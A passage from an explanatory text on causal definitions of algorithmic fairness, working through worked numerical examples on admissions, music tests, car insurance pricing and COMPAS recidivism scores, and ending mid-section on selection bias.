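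*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* also proves a more general result. Under mild assumptions, policies that satisfy the causal version of equalized odds or path-specific fairness are strongly Pareto dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. Efficient policies admit people above a cut-off on the chance of graduating, which may differ by group. The causal version of equalized odds places one condition on these cut-offs among future graduates and another among future non-graduates, and the cut-offs can almost never meet both. The lottery result needs stronger assumptions. If changing someone's race would shift every score by the same amount, the university could use two cut-offs that far apart, much like a lender that subtracts group means. If it also recorded age, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

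Nilforoshan and colleagues conclude that a university should put its goals, including diversity, directly into the objective and use causal reasoning to predict the effects of its decisions. They acknowledge that those effects are hard to estimate and that people disagree about the goals.

A defender of causal constraints can reply that policies are compared in the proof only by how many graduates and how much diversity they produce. Someone who thinks it is unfair to applicants to lose a place because of unequal access to coaching may accept a lower number of graduates to prevent it. The general proof also applies to policies that satisfy a constraint exactly, and does not show that the loss is always large or that a looser constraint would cause a substantial loss. The better policies may require different cut-offs for different races, which American universities can no longer openly use.

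The results are also less damaging to a university that declares the whole test score admissible, as in the drop-out example. It can then use a single cut-off on the score, which satisfies Ŷ ⊥ A | T. This is inefficient if, among applicants at the cut-off, those from the target group are more likely to graduate than the others, because the university could gain both graduates and diversity by giving them some of the others' places. If they are equally or less likely to graduate, and the chance of graduating rises with the score in each group, the cut-off is efficient because no alternative improves both.

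## A music test: what happens when the protected attribute is left out

A music school wants to predict which students will pass the test at the end of a course. The only feature it has is the result of an initial test, which is biased against women. Ashurst and colleagues adapted this case from Chiappa and Isaac. Its graph has the same shape as the one for the biased credit rating:

gender → initial test ← aptitude → final test

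The label is the final test result, and the school does not observe aptitude. The only path from gender to the label has a collider at the initial test, so the label is independent of gender. Men and women pass the final test equally often, but a model trained on these labels still favours men.

Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group has high aptitude. In both groups, 95% of students with high aptitude pass the final test, compared with 5% of the others. All the men with high aptitude pass the initial test, but only 90% of the women with high aptitude do. Among students with low aptitude, 5% of each gender pass the initial test.

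| Initial test result and aptitude | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, high aptitude | 500 | 450 |
| Passed, low aptitude | 25 | 25 |
| Failed, high aptitude | 0 | 50 |
| Failed, low aptitude | 475 | 475 |

Of the 1,000 students who pass the initial test, 950 have high aptitude, so the chance that one of the 1,000 passes the final test is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Of the 1,000 who fail the initial test, 50 have high aptitude, so the chance is 0.095. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts these two numbers.

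In the initial test, 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women pass, so the gap between their average predictions is 0.05 × (0.905 − 0.095), or about 0.04. Any prediction that depends only on the initial test has a gap of 0.05 times the difference between its two values, so the school cannot avoid a gap by choosing other values.

If the model also uses gender, the best predictions change:

| Students | Prediction without gender | Prediction with gender |
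|---|---|---|
| Men who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Women who passed it | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Men who failed it | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Women who failed it | 0.095 | 0.136 |

The average prediction is now 0.5 for both men and women, so the gap is 0. (Ashurst and colleagues print 0.01 for men who failed the initial test. All of these men have low aptitude, so the stated probabilities give 0.05. With 0.01, women's average would be about 0.02 higher than men's.)

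### Why gender helps to interpret the test

Gender alone is useless for predicting the final test. But the initial test is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path from gender through aptitude to the final test. A woman who failed the initial test may still have high aptitude, while a man who failed it cannot, so gender helps the model infer aptitude from the initial result.

A model that uses only the initial test fails all three fairness criteria. It fails demographic parity and equalized odds because gender has a direct arrow to the test. It fails calibration by group because conditioning on the test opens a path between gender and passing. Among students with a prediction of 0.095, 5% of men and 14% of women go on to pass. A school that checked features one at a time would reject both the initial test and gender, but a model that uses both is calibrated by group and has equal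 average predictions for men and women.

Chiappa and Isaac show the correction exactly in a linear version. Let A be 1 for men and −1 for women, in equal numbers, and let aptitude M have mean 0 and variance 1. The initial score is X = αA + βM and the final score is Y = γM. The best linear prediction from X alone is

Ŷ = γβ·X / (α² + β²)

This depends on gender because X does. If the model can also use A, the best prediction is

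Ŷ = (γ/β)·(X − αA) = γM

For example, let α be 0.5 and β and γ be 1. Without gender as an input, the prediction is 0.8M + 0.4A, so a man gets 0.8 more than a woman with the same aptitude. If gender is included, the prediction is M, because gender's direct influence on the prediction cancels its influence through the initial score. This is another violation of faithfulness, but here training produces it without any fairness constraint.

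The usual objection to fairness through unawareness is that other features act as proxies for the protected attribute. That is hardly the problem here, since someone who guessed a student's gender from the initial test result would be right only 52.5% of the time. Leaving out gender does harm because the model then cannot correct for the test's bias. (Matt Kusner and colleagues had noticed the same effect in an example about red cars and insurance, which the next section covers.)

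### Measuring the gap that a model adds

Ashurst and colleagues compare the gap in a model's predictions with the gap in its labels. They call the difference introduced total variation (ITV). For two groups a and b,

ITV = |E(Ŷ | a) − E(Ŷ | b)| − |E(Y | a) − E(Y | b)|

where E means the average. ITV is positive if the model widens the gap, zero if it reproduces it and negative if it narrows it. In the music example without gender, the gap is 0.04 in the predictions and 0 in the labels, so ITV is 0.04.

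When the label is yes or no and the prediction is between 0 and 1, equalized odds rules out a positive ITV, because the gap in predictions then equals the gap in labels multiplied by a number no larger than 1, as in the lending example. For yes-or-no predictions, calibration by group rules out a negative ITV. The sign of ITV is not enough to show that either criterion holds.

Ashurst and colleagues also derive an identity that connects all three criteria. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero only if they are independent:

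I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; A) = I(Ŷ; A | Y) − I(Y; A | Ŷ)

I(Ŷ; A) measures how far the predictions depart from demographic parity. The terms on the right-hand side measure violations of equalized odds and of calibration by group. None of these quantities can be negative, so the violations of demographic parity and calibration must add up to at least I(Y; A). If the label is statistically dependent on A, no prediction can satisfy both demographic parity and calibration, and a prediction that nearly satisfies one may have to violate the other substantially.

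### How yes-or-no predictions widen a small gap

The size of the gap also depends on the loss function, which is the measure of error that training minimises. Ashurst and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test:

gender → degree → hiring test

The model's only input is the applicant's degree. Among men, 80% studied mathematics and 20% statistics, and among women the figures are reversed. Mathematicians pass the test 51% of the time and statisticians 49% of the time, so 50.6% of men and 49.4% of women pass, a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

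If the model minimises squared error, it predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians. The gap in average predictions is again 0.012, and ITV is 0. If the model must predict yes or no and minimises the number of errors, it predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which means predicting success for 80% of men and 20% of women. The gap is then 0.6 and ITV is 0.588, although mathematicians and statisticians are almost equally likely to pass.

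Adding gender would not help with this loss. Within each degree, men and women pass equally often, so the best yes-or-no answers would stay the same. Adding gender also would not help the music school if it had to give yes-or-no answers. Women who failed the initial test have a 14% chance of passing the final one, which is higher than men's chance but still well below half. With or without gender, the model would predict success for everyone who passed the initial test, and the gap would be 0.05.

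The school could instead accept each student with a probability equal to the prediction. If gender is an input, it would accept half of the men and half of the women, but of two students with identical records, one could be accepted and the other rejected. A prediction that is itself an amount, such as an insurance payout, needs neither a cut-off nor a lottery.

### Two tests for an introduced gap

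A developer can use the graph to check for a possible gap before training a model. Ashurst and colleagues add a node for the loss, with arrows from the label and the prediction. A feature is requisite if it is d-connected to the loss given the prediction and all the other features. Such a feature may still help to predict the label when the model has all the others. In the loan graph, for example, hair colour is not requisite for a model that also uses the credit rating, because the rating blocks the only path from hair colour to repayment. Every problem has an optimal model that uses only requisite features.

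The general criterion applies to any loss function. A graph is compatible with a positive ITV for every optimal model if and only if some requisite feature is d-connected to A. For the "only if" part, suppose that no requisite feature is d-connected to A. An optimal model that uses only requisite features then makes predictions that are independent of A, so its gap is zero and cannot be wider than the gap in the labels.

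Ashurst and colleagues prove the "if" part by showing that, for any graph that meets the condition, they can choose probabilities that produce a gap. When a feature affects the label through a directed path, they use an extreme version of the hiring test in which the feature always matches A. The gap is then 0.02 in the labels and 1 in the yes-or-no predictions.

When the path to the label runs through a collider, as in the music example, the paper's example uses a feature that is informative in only one group. In both groups, the label is 1 for 60% of people and −1 for 40%, so it averages 0.2. The feature equals the label in one group and is always 0 in the other. The best model that can predict only 1 or −1 copies the feature in the first group and predicts 1 for everyone in the second. Its predictions therefore average 0.2 in the first group and 1 in the second, even though the labels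 have the same distribution in both.

A stricter criterion applies to squared error, cross-entropy and other losses for which the best prediction is the average label given the inputs. With these losses, every optimal model can have a positive ITV only if the general criterion holds and, in addition,

- A is not an input to the model, and
- A is d-connected to the loss given the inputs.

If A is an input, the model already knows it. If A is d-separated from the loss given the inputs, knowing A would not improve the prediction. In either case,

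E(Ŷ | a) = E( E(Y | inputs) | a ) = E( E(Y | inputs, a) | a ) = E(Y | a)

Each group's average prediction therefore equals its average label, so ITV is 0. The music test without gender meets all the conditions, but the hiring test fails the last one because degree blocks the only path from gender to the result.

So with a loss of this kind, a developer can always remove an introduced gap by adding A as an input, if the model is optimal. But the predictions then reproduce any gap in the labels. If the labels are unfair, this can make matters worse. In the CV example from the previous section, adding gender would increase the gap in predictions from 0.72 to 2 points.

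Both criteria can rule out an introduced gap but cannot confirm one. To find out how often gaps occur, Ashurst and colleagues generated random graphs with six variables and random probabilities, taking 1,000 that met each criterion. When the model minimised the number of errors, ITV was greater than 0.01 in 20% of the cases that met the general criterion. The same was true of 16% of the cases that met the stricter criterion, using the losses that criterion covers. Real data do not come from random graphs, so these percentages do not reliably show how often the problem arises in lending or hiring. They do suggest that it is not rare, and that a graph that meets either criterion may still be harmless.

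### Who gains and who loses

Adding gender slightly lowers the prediction for women who passed the initial test, from 0.905 to 0.903. Fewer women with high aptitude pass, so a pass is slightly weaker evidence of aptitude for a woman than for a man. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that talented women who passed may consider this unfair, since they overcame a biased test and the model lowers their predictions because of that bias.

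The women who gain from adding gender are those who failed the initial test, and 475 of those 525 have low aptitude. The model cannot distinguish the talented women in this group from the rest, so it raises the prediction for all of them. On average, adding gender raises the prediction by 0.002 for women with high aptitude and 0.039 for women with low aptitude. Equalized odds still fails by almost as much as before. Among students who go on to pass the final test, the average prediction is about 0.87 for men and 0.79 for women, whether or not the model uses gender.

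The small reduction for women who passed can also have large consequences if the school ranks students. Suppose it has 500 places and gives them to the students with the highest predictions. With gender as an input, the 525 men who passed the initial test rank above every woman, so men get all the places. Without gender, everyone who passed has the same prediction, and a lottery among them would give women about 47.5% of the places. ITV is 0 with gender as an input, even though no woman gets in, because it compares average predictions rather than decisions.

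A school that ranks students would therefore need separate rankings for men and women, or a better initial test. If all the women with high aptitude passed the initial test, as the men do, the model would predict 0.907 for all of them and would not need gender.

### What happens when developers drop the attribute

Experiments also suggest that the effect of dropping the protected attribute A depends on the graph. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports how dropping A changed the gap in true positive rates in six public datasets, covering subjects such as income, reoffending and heart disease. On the original data, the gap narrowed by 0.02 to 0.09 in five datasets and widened by 0.05 in the heart disease data.

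They then used algorithms that infer causal graphs from data. These algorithms often cannot determine the direction of every arrow, so several graphs may fit the data equally well. They generated new data from these graphs and searched for pairs of graphs in which dropping the attribute had different effects. In data based on the American census, dropping gender narrowed the gap by 0.13 under one graph and widened it by 0.09 under another, with almost no difference in the models' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy.

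The paper's results table gives different figures for the census data. With decision trees, the gap widens by 0.06 under one graph and narrows by 0.06 under another, but with logistic regression it narrows under both. The sizes of the effects therefore deserve less weight than the finding that their direction can change. The differences are also not typical, because the researchers looked for contrasting graphs. Some of the graphs are hard to accept, too. In one, occupation affects gender, which Monjezi and colleagues interpret as occupation shaping how society perceives gender.

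Their method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, but the music example depends on one. Given only gender and the two test results, an algorithm that made this assumption would infer that the final test affects the initial test, even though students take the initial test first. A developer who suspects a biased feature should therefore include the hidden cause in the graph, even without data on it, and compare models with and without the protected attribute A.

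### Whether the law allows A as an input

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes this kind of correction hard for lenders. A model that gives a man and a woman different scores when their other features are identical appears to break the act's ban on sex discrimination, even if the purpose is to correct a biased feature.

Lenders used to have a limited exception for special purpose credit programmes, which serve people who would probably not get credit on the usual terms. These programmes could require participants to share a characteristic such as race or sex, and the lender could ask about it and consider it when deciding who was eligible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under the act, has removed most of this exception for companies. According to the agency's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, its 2026 rule bars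 creditors from using race, colour, national origin or sex as the shared characteristic.

This rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), also rejects disparate-impact liability under the act. A lender in the music school's position now has a strong legal reason to leave gender out, and the agency no longer considers the resulting gap unlawful in itself. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree.

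European law now lets more organisations use certain protected attributes to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data for this purpose in exceptional cases. These categories include race, religion and health, but not sex. The amendment extends the permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems.

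An organisation may process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice, as ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction* sets out. The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

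These conditions suit a lender that uses race to audit a model or to adjust it during training. They are harder to meet when the model needs every new applicant's race, because the correction continues for as long as the model is in use. The amendment also provides a legal basis only for processing the data, so a lender that gives people different scores because of their race still has to comply with anti-discrimination law.

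## Car insurance: descendants of the protected attribute, and attributes that are not root nodes

An insurer wants to set prices by predicting how many accidents each driver will have. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, imagine that aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to buy red cars. Drivers of one race tend to buy red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents:

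race → red car ← aggressiveness → accidents

The insurer sees the car's color but not the driver's aggressiveness. The graph has the same shape as in the music test, so a model that uses only the car's color overcharges drivers of the race that likes red cars, and adding race as an input can correct this. Kusner and colleagues use the example to introduce counterfactual fairness, a criterion for individuals that a prediction meets if it would have been the same had the person's race been different.

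### The same driver with a different race

A graph alone does not tell us which car a particular driver would have bought. For that we need structural equations, which compute each variable from its parents and from background variables that nothing else in the model affects. Here is an invented set for the red cars:

X = A + U

Y = 500 + 100·U

A is 1 for drivers of the race that prefers red cars and 0 for everyone else, and the two groups are the same size. X measures how red the car is, Y is the expected cost of claims in dollars, and U is aggressiveness, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups.

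Kusner and colleagues follow Pearl's three steps for answering a counterfactual question:

1. Infer the background variables from what we know about the person. A driver with A = 1 and X = 3 must have U = 2.
2. Replace the equation for A with the other value, A = 0.
3. Recompute the remaining variables. U is still 2, so X would have been 2.

Formally, a prediction is counterfactually fair if, for all x, a and y and every other possible value a′,

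P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means that we set A to a′ and use the equations to recompute the variables that depend on A. Both sides condition on the same actual person.

The best linear model without race charges 500 + 80·(X − 0.5). Our driver pays $700 but would have paid $620 as a member of the other race. With race as an input, the model charges 500 + 100·(X − A), so the driver would pay $700 as a member of either race.

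A driver of the other race with an equally red car pays $800 under the second model, because X = 3 and A = 0 imply U = 3. Two people with the same car pay different prices because of their race, yet the prices are still counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues explain that these two people have different background variables, while their criterion compares one person with themselves.

Adding race to the model does not always make it fair. Suppose red cars also cause accidents, so that Y = 500 + 100·U + 50·X. A model that uses X and A now predicts claims exactly, including the $50 that race adds through the car, so our driver would have paid $50 less as a member of the other race. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about neighbourhoods, where heavier policing leads to more recorded arrests. In such cases they would base the prediction on U alone.

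### Why non-descendants are safe

Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it is a function of non-descendants of A. We can compute any non-descendant W from its parents, its parents from their parents, and so on back to the background variables U. A never appears in this calculation, because otherwise W would be a descendant of A. Setting A to another value therefore leaves W, and any function of such variables, unchanged for every value of U. Both sides of the definition use the same distribution of U, the one given X = x and A = a, so they are equal.

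The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The price 500 + 100·(X − A) uses race and one of its descendants, but their influences cancel. This cancellation depends on the equations being right, whereas the lemma requires only the graph to be right.

### Law-school grades

In many problems, every useful feature is a descendant of A. Kusner and colleagues therefore describe three levels of modelling, which make increasingly strong assumptions:

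- **Level 1** uses only observed non-descendants of A.
- **Level 2** adds unobserved causes, such as a student's knowledge, and infers their probable values from the data.
- **Level 3** uses exact equations, such as a test score that equals a group average plus an individual error. The model can then calculate the error and use it as an input.

They tried these on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and the score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They assumed that race and sex affect both earlier grades and LSAT scores, which left no features for Level 1. For Level 2, they assumed that a student's knowledge affects earlier grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades, and is independent of race and sex. For Level 3, they predicted each student's earlier grades and LSAT score from race and sex, and used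 the differences between the actual and predicted values as features.

| Model | Inputs | Prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Race, sex, earlier grades, LSAT | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Individual errors in earlier grades and LSAT | 0.918 |

Level 3 increases the error by about 5% over the full model, and Level 2 by about 6%. These increases look small partly because first-year grades are hard to predict from these data, as Silva (2024) points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

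To test the first two models, Kusner and colleagues simulated students from the Level 2 equations and then changed their race or sex. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, though the unaware model was closer to being fair. Changing sex made little difference, because in the fitted equations sex had almost no effect on earlier grades or LSAT scores.

The simulation assumes that the Level 2 equations are true, so it cannot test them. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even experimental data. They recommend treating the untestable parts as conjectures.

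Silva, one of the paper's co-authors, defends the criterion with an example about disability. Suppose two applicants have the same score, and one has a disability that halves the time she can study. She would have scored higher without it, so a model that considers each applicant's score both with and without the disability will rank her at least as high as the other applicant. But Silva accepts that her disability may also make law school harder, and a fairer prediction does not change that. He suggests that institutions share the burden of failure, for example by helping struggling students to transfer.

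### When something else affects the attribute

In all these graphs, A is a root. Baer and colleagues drop this assumption in an insurance example where the protected attribute is religion:

religion ← personality → traffic tickets → accident

The insurer sees past tickets but not personality. Tickets are not a descendant of religion, but a backdoor path through personality connects the two.

Suppose that half of all drivers are cautious and half are bold. Religion a includes 80% of cautious drivers and 20% of bold ones, and everyone else belongs to religion b. Whatever their religion, 10% of cautious drivers and 50% of bold drivers have a ticket. The insurer charges $1,000 to drivers with a ticket and $600 to the rest.

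| Drivers | Share with a ticket | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Actual members of religion a | 18% | $672 |
| Actual members of religion b | 42% | $768 |
| Everyone, if we set religion to a | 30% | $720 |
| Everyone, if we set religion to b | 30% | $720 |

Demographic parity compares the first two rows, so it forbids the use of tickets. Equalized odds forbids them too, because conditioning on accidents does not block the backdoor path. Baer and colleagues instead require that religion have no total effect on the prediction:

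P(Ŷ | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ | do(A = b))

Setting religion by intervention deletes the arrow from personality to religion. Each religion then has the same mix of cautious and bold drivers, as in the last two rows, so tickets pass the test. Tickets also pass under counterfactual fairness because they are not a descendant of religion.

The total-effect requirement is weaker than counterfactual fairness because it averages over people. Suppose half of drivers live in cities, regardless of religion. An insurer charges city drivers $600 if they belong to religion a and $800 if they belong to religion b, and the reverse in the countryside. Setting everyone's religion to a or b gives the same distribution of prices, but every driver would have paid $200 more or less with the other religion. Kusner and colleagues rejected averages as a standard of fairness for this reason.

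Baer and colleagues would also let the insurer use aspects of personality that it infers, but this is safe only if it infers them without using religion. Among drivers with no tickets, 12% of religion a are bold, compared with 69% of religion b. An insurer that uses religion to guess who is bold would therefore charge drivers with clean records different prices because of their religion. In the red-car example, the insurer needs race to remove race's influence on the car, but here religion has no influence on tickets to remove.

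### Which verdict is right

Tickets seem fair to use if the graph is right. They reflect how people drive, and converting would not improve anyone's record. But the police may also stop members of religion b more often for the same driving. The graph then needs an arrow from religion to tickets, which makes tickets a descendant of religion, and a price based on them no longer passes the fairness test. Since personality is unobserved, records of religion, tickets and accidents may fit either graph. Someone could also object to members of religion b paying $96 more on average, whatever the cause.

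One way to settle the matter is to protect A's ancestors too. Kusner and colleagues' criterion allows a model to use a parent of A, such as the mother's race, but they expected that people would normally protect all of A's ancestors.

If the protected set includes all the ancestors of the protected attribute, it behaves like a root. The descendant rule from the loan example then applies and the two criteria agree, provided that the graph includes all common causes. In the religion example, personality becomes protected and tickets are a descendant of it, so both criteria forbid using tickets.

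But using the mother's race to set prices is a way of discriminating by race, whereas few people think insurers should ignore every effect of personality on driving. Silva writes that protecting ancestors "was never a fundamental property" of counterfactual fairness, and that the paragraph recommending it came out of a discussion with reviewers. He thinks people have to judge which attributes to protect, and may revise the list after seeing the graph. This seems right, but it means the criterion can't settle the case of tickets by itself.

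*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, May 2026) proposes extending protection in the other direction, to every feature reachable from A by following the arrows forwards. When A is sex, this rule protects maternity leave but not employment. Cooper and Bousdira considered protecting every feature logically tied to A, but found this too broad, since it would protect employment merely because only employed people can be on maternity leave.

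For the insurer, this rule protects red cars but not tickets, since no arrows lead from religion to tickets. Cooper and Bousdira also recognise that a protected attribute may acceptably influence a decision through some features, such as the admissible features in the university example. They leave experts in each field to identify these features.

### Whether race can be a cause

Counterfactual fairness assumes that we can imagine changing a person's race or sex while keeping their background variables the same. Scholars including Issa Kohler-Hausmann, Lily Hu, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart are associated with the objection that race and sex are not single things that anyone could change this way.

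Silva summarises, and dismisses as a "zombie", the argument that we cannot meaningfully call race a cause. Race has many components, the argument goes, and it is not obvious that any one intervention could control them all. If ancestry, appearance, upbringing and neighbourhood are all part of race, it is unclear which of them we should change and which we should hold fixed. If the argument is right, the arrow from race to red cars has no clear meaning.

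Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many specific interventions. Each may be possible alone, even if nobody could carry them all out together. Changing the name on a job application, for example, tests the effect of perceived race. Kusner and colleagues also argue that we can call unfairness real only because plausible chains of causes lead from race to people's outcomes.

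The reply shows that aspects of race can be causes, but an insurer still has to say which aspect A represents in its graph. If A is perceived race, car colour is not a descendant of A, because changing the name on an insurance application would not change the applicant's car, so the insurer may use it. If A includes upbringing, car colour may be a descendant, in which case the insurer cannot use it.

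Demographic parity avoids this problem, because it requires only that prices be statistically independent of recorded race. Another option is a counterfactual criterion that does not involve intervening on race. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes such criteria and applies them to the law-school data, where they can lead to different choices of model.

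### Causal graphs in insurance pricing

Actuaries have begun to use these ideas. *A fair price to pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) uses causal graphs to study proxy discrimination, which remains possible after an insurer removes a prohibited attribute from its model. *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2026) lists sex in Europe, race in Texas, religion in California and credit scores in Ontario as examples of sensitive attributes. European rules forbid both direct and indirect discrimination by sex, according to *Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2023). That paper defines a price as directly discriminatory if it explicitly depends on the attribute, so if sex took the place of race in the red-car example, the correction X − A would count as direct discrimination.

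The 2026 toolbox compares five prices. The **best-estimate** price is the expected cost of claims given everything the insurer knows, including the sensitive attribute. The **unaware** price is the expected cost given the same information without that attribute. The **aware** price is the average of the best-estimate prices for each possible value of the attribute, using the same weights for every driver. The **corrective** price uses the attribute to give every group the same distribution of prices, and the **hyperaware** price approximates the corrective price without using the attribute.

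The difference between the unaware and aware prices measures proxy effects. For example, suppose 40% of all drivers belong to group 1, and drivers with certain features cost $300 if they belong to group 1 and $200 otherwise. The aware price is 0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $200 = $240. If 80% of the drivers with these features belong to group 1, the unaware price is $280. The extra $40 comes from using the features to guess the driver's group.

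Côté and colleagues calculated these prices for about 768,000 vehicles that an insurer covered in Québec in 2016 and 2017, with credit score as the sensitive attribute. About 40% of the sample had low scores. The claims were for damage in accidents where the driver was at fault, and averaged about $190 a year. The table shows how far apart the two groups' price distributions and loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) were.

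| Price | Distance between prices | Distance between loss ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | $117 | 0.04 |
| Unaware | $63 | 0.28 |
| Aware | $50 | 0.34 |
| Hyperaware | $50 | 0.39 |
| Corrective | $1 | 0.60 |

Removing the credit score cuts the distance between prices by almost half, and removing proxy effects cuts it by another $13. The remaining $50 comes from other features, such as driving experience, which is strongly correlated with credit score. Some people are affected more than the average. If the insurer removed only the credit score, most drivers would get a modest discount, but Côté and colleagues estimate that a vulnerable minority could pay 15% to 30% too much.

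These calculations assume that no unobserved variable affects both the features and the claims. The red-car example violates this assumption because aggressiveness affects both. The best estimate there is 500 + 100·(X − A), and averaging over race gives an aware price of 500 + 100·(X − 0.5). Both races cost the insurer the same, but this price is $100 higher on average for the race that prefers red cars, while the linear price without race is $80 higher. The aware price therefore increases the effect of race in this graph, contrary to the description in *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) of this kind of price as removing both the direct and the indirect causal effects of the attribute.

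Credit history may not be a root either. In an illustrative graph, Côté and colleagues draw income as an unobserved cause of both credit history and the cost of claims. As with religion in the tickets example, changing credit history alone would then not affect claims, and a criterion based on intervention would allow the insurer to use features that depend on income but not on credit history. The corrective price would still remove the resulting gap.

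Counterfactual fairness "remains underexplored in the insurance industry", according to *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025). It proposes estimating how much each customer's price would change if their sensitive attribute were different, then taking the median over groups of similar customers. A median of zero could hide large increases for some customers and large reductions for others, so the paper also examines the full distribution of the estimates.

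## Recidivism scores: biased labels and selected samples

COMPAS, the reoffending score mentioned earlier, is a commercial product, and its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), does not publish the exact method. Each defendant goes through a 137-point assessment, and the court sees a score from 1 to 10, where 1–4 means low risk, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Chiappa and Isaac give these figures:

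| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 52% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 58% | 33% |
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, since they were much more likely to get a high rating and then not reoffend. Northpointe replied that a rating meant about the same thing in both groups. The table roughly supports this. It implies that about 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants rated medium or high reoffended, compared with about 36% and 29% of those rated low. ProPublica was in effect asking for equalized odds, and Northpointe was defending calibration by group. An imperfect score cannot satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates.

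Chiappa and Isaac think both sides skipped a question, which is how the data arose. They suggest this graph:

race → recorded reoffending

race → prior arrests → recorded reoffending

Police patrol some neighbourhoods much more than others, and the residents of the heavily patrolled ones are disproportionately non-white and poor. They are more likely to be caught for the same conduct, which affects both their prior arrests and the label. Chiappa and Isaac argue that if either path is unfair, equalized odds and calibration are both the wrong criteria, because they only compare the score with the record. A score that predicted every new arrest perfectly would satisfy both criteria, removing the conflict between them, and still reproduce all of the bias in policing.

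How much this matters depends on how much of the 13-point gap in recorded reoffending comes from policing. Plečko and Bareinboim found almost no direct effect of race on recorded reoffending in the same county. If their estimates are right, biased policing would matter mainly through the prior record.

### Three ways to link race with the label

Anthis and Veitch consider cases where A does not influence what the label is meant to measure, and the two are correlated only because of how the data was recorded or collected. They split the features into a part that A affects and a part it does not. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only the unaffected part, and they ask which group criterion it satisfies.

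Their answer rests on three assumptions:

- A is a root, with no hidden common cause linking it to the features or the label.
- The association between A and Y is "purely spurious", a term from Veitch and colleagues. It means that Y ⊥ X | (A, unaffected features), so anyone who knows A and the unaffected features learns nothing more about Y from the affected ones.
- Faithfulness holds between A, Y and the prediction.

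The second assumption is hard to satisfy for recidivism. Prior arrests depend on race if policing is biased, but they also depend on past offending, so they help predict reoffending even when we know the person's race and age. Chiappa and Isaac's graph therefore violates this assumption. The three cases below are simpler than the real COMPAS data.

**A biased label.** Suppose race affects whether police record a crime but not whether someone commits one:

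unaffected features → reoffending → recorded reoffending ← race

race → affected features

The only path between race and the unaffected features has a collider at the recorded label. The collider blocks the path when we condition on nothing, so a predictor that uses only unaffected features satisfies demographic parity. Equalized odds conditions on the recorded label, which opens the path. Calibration fails because conditioning on a prediction cannot block the direct arrow from race to the label.

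Suppose half of each group is young, and 60% of young people and 20% of older people reoffend, whatever their race. Police record half of the offences in group a and three quarters in group b. The court flags everyone who is young.

**Selection on the label.** Here the label is accurate, but some people are missing from the data. Let S be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. Every row has S = 1, so any analysis of the dataset conditions on S, even though S is not a column. If A and another variable both affect S, then S is a collider, and the path through it is open in every such analysis.

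Anthis and Veitch's example is a model that detects a disease from laboratory results. Sick people are more likely to have the tests done, and so are people of higher socioeconomic status:

laboratory results — disease → S ← socioeconomic status

The line without an arrowhead means the influence could run either way. Status and the results are connected through S, so demographic parity fails. The disease is a non-collider on that path, so conditioning on it blocks the path and equalized odds holds. Calibration fails because the results are not on the part of the path that runs from status through S to the disease, so conditioning on them does not block it.

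Suppose 20% of people have the disease in both a richer group a and a poorer group b. A marker shows up in 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. In group a, 80% of the sick and 40% of the healthy get tested, compared with 60% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in group b. The model predicts disease for everyone with the marker.

The association depends on these rates. If sick people in both groups were twice as likely as healthy people to get tested, disease and status would remain independent among those tested, even though we condition on a collider. The faithfulness assumption rules out such coincidences.

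**Selection on the features.** In the third case, a bank has records only of its own customers, and both finances and the protected attribute affect who becomes one:

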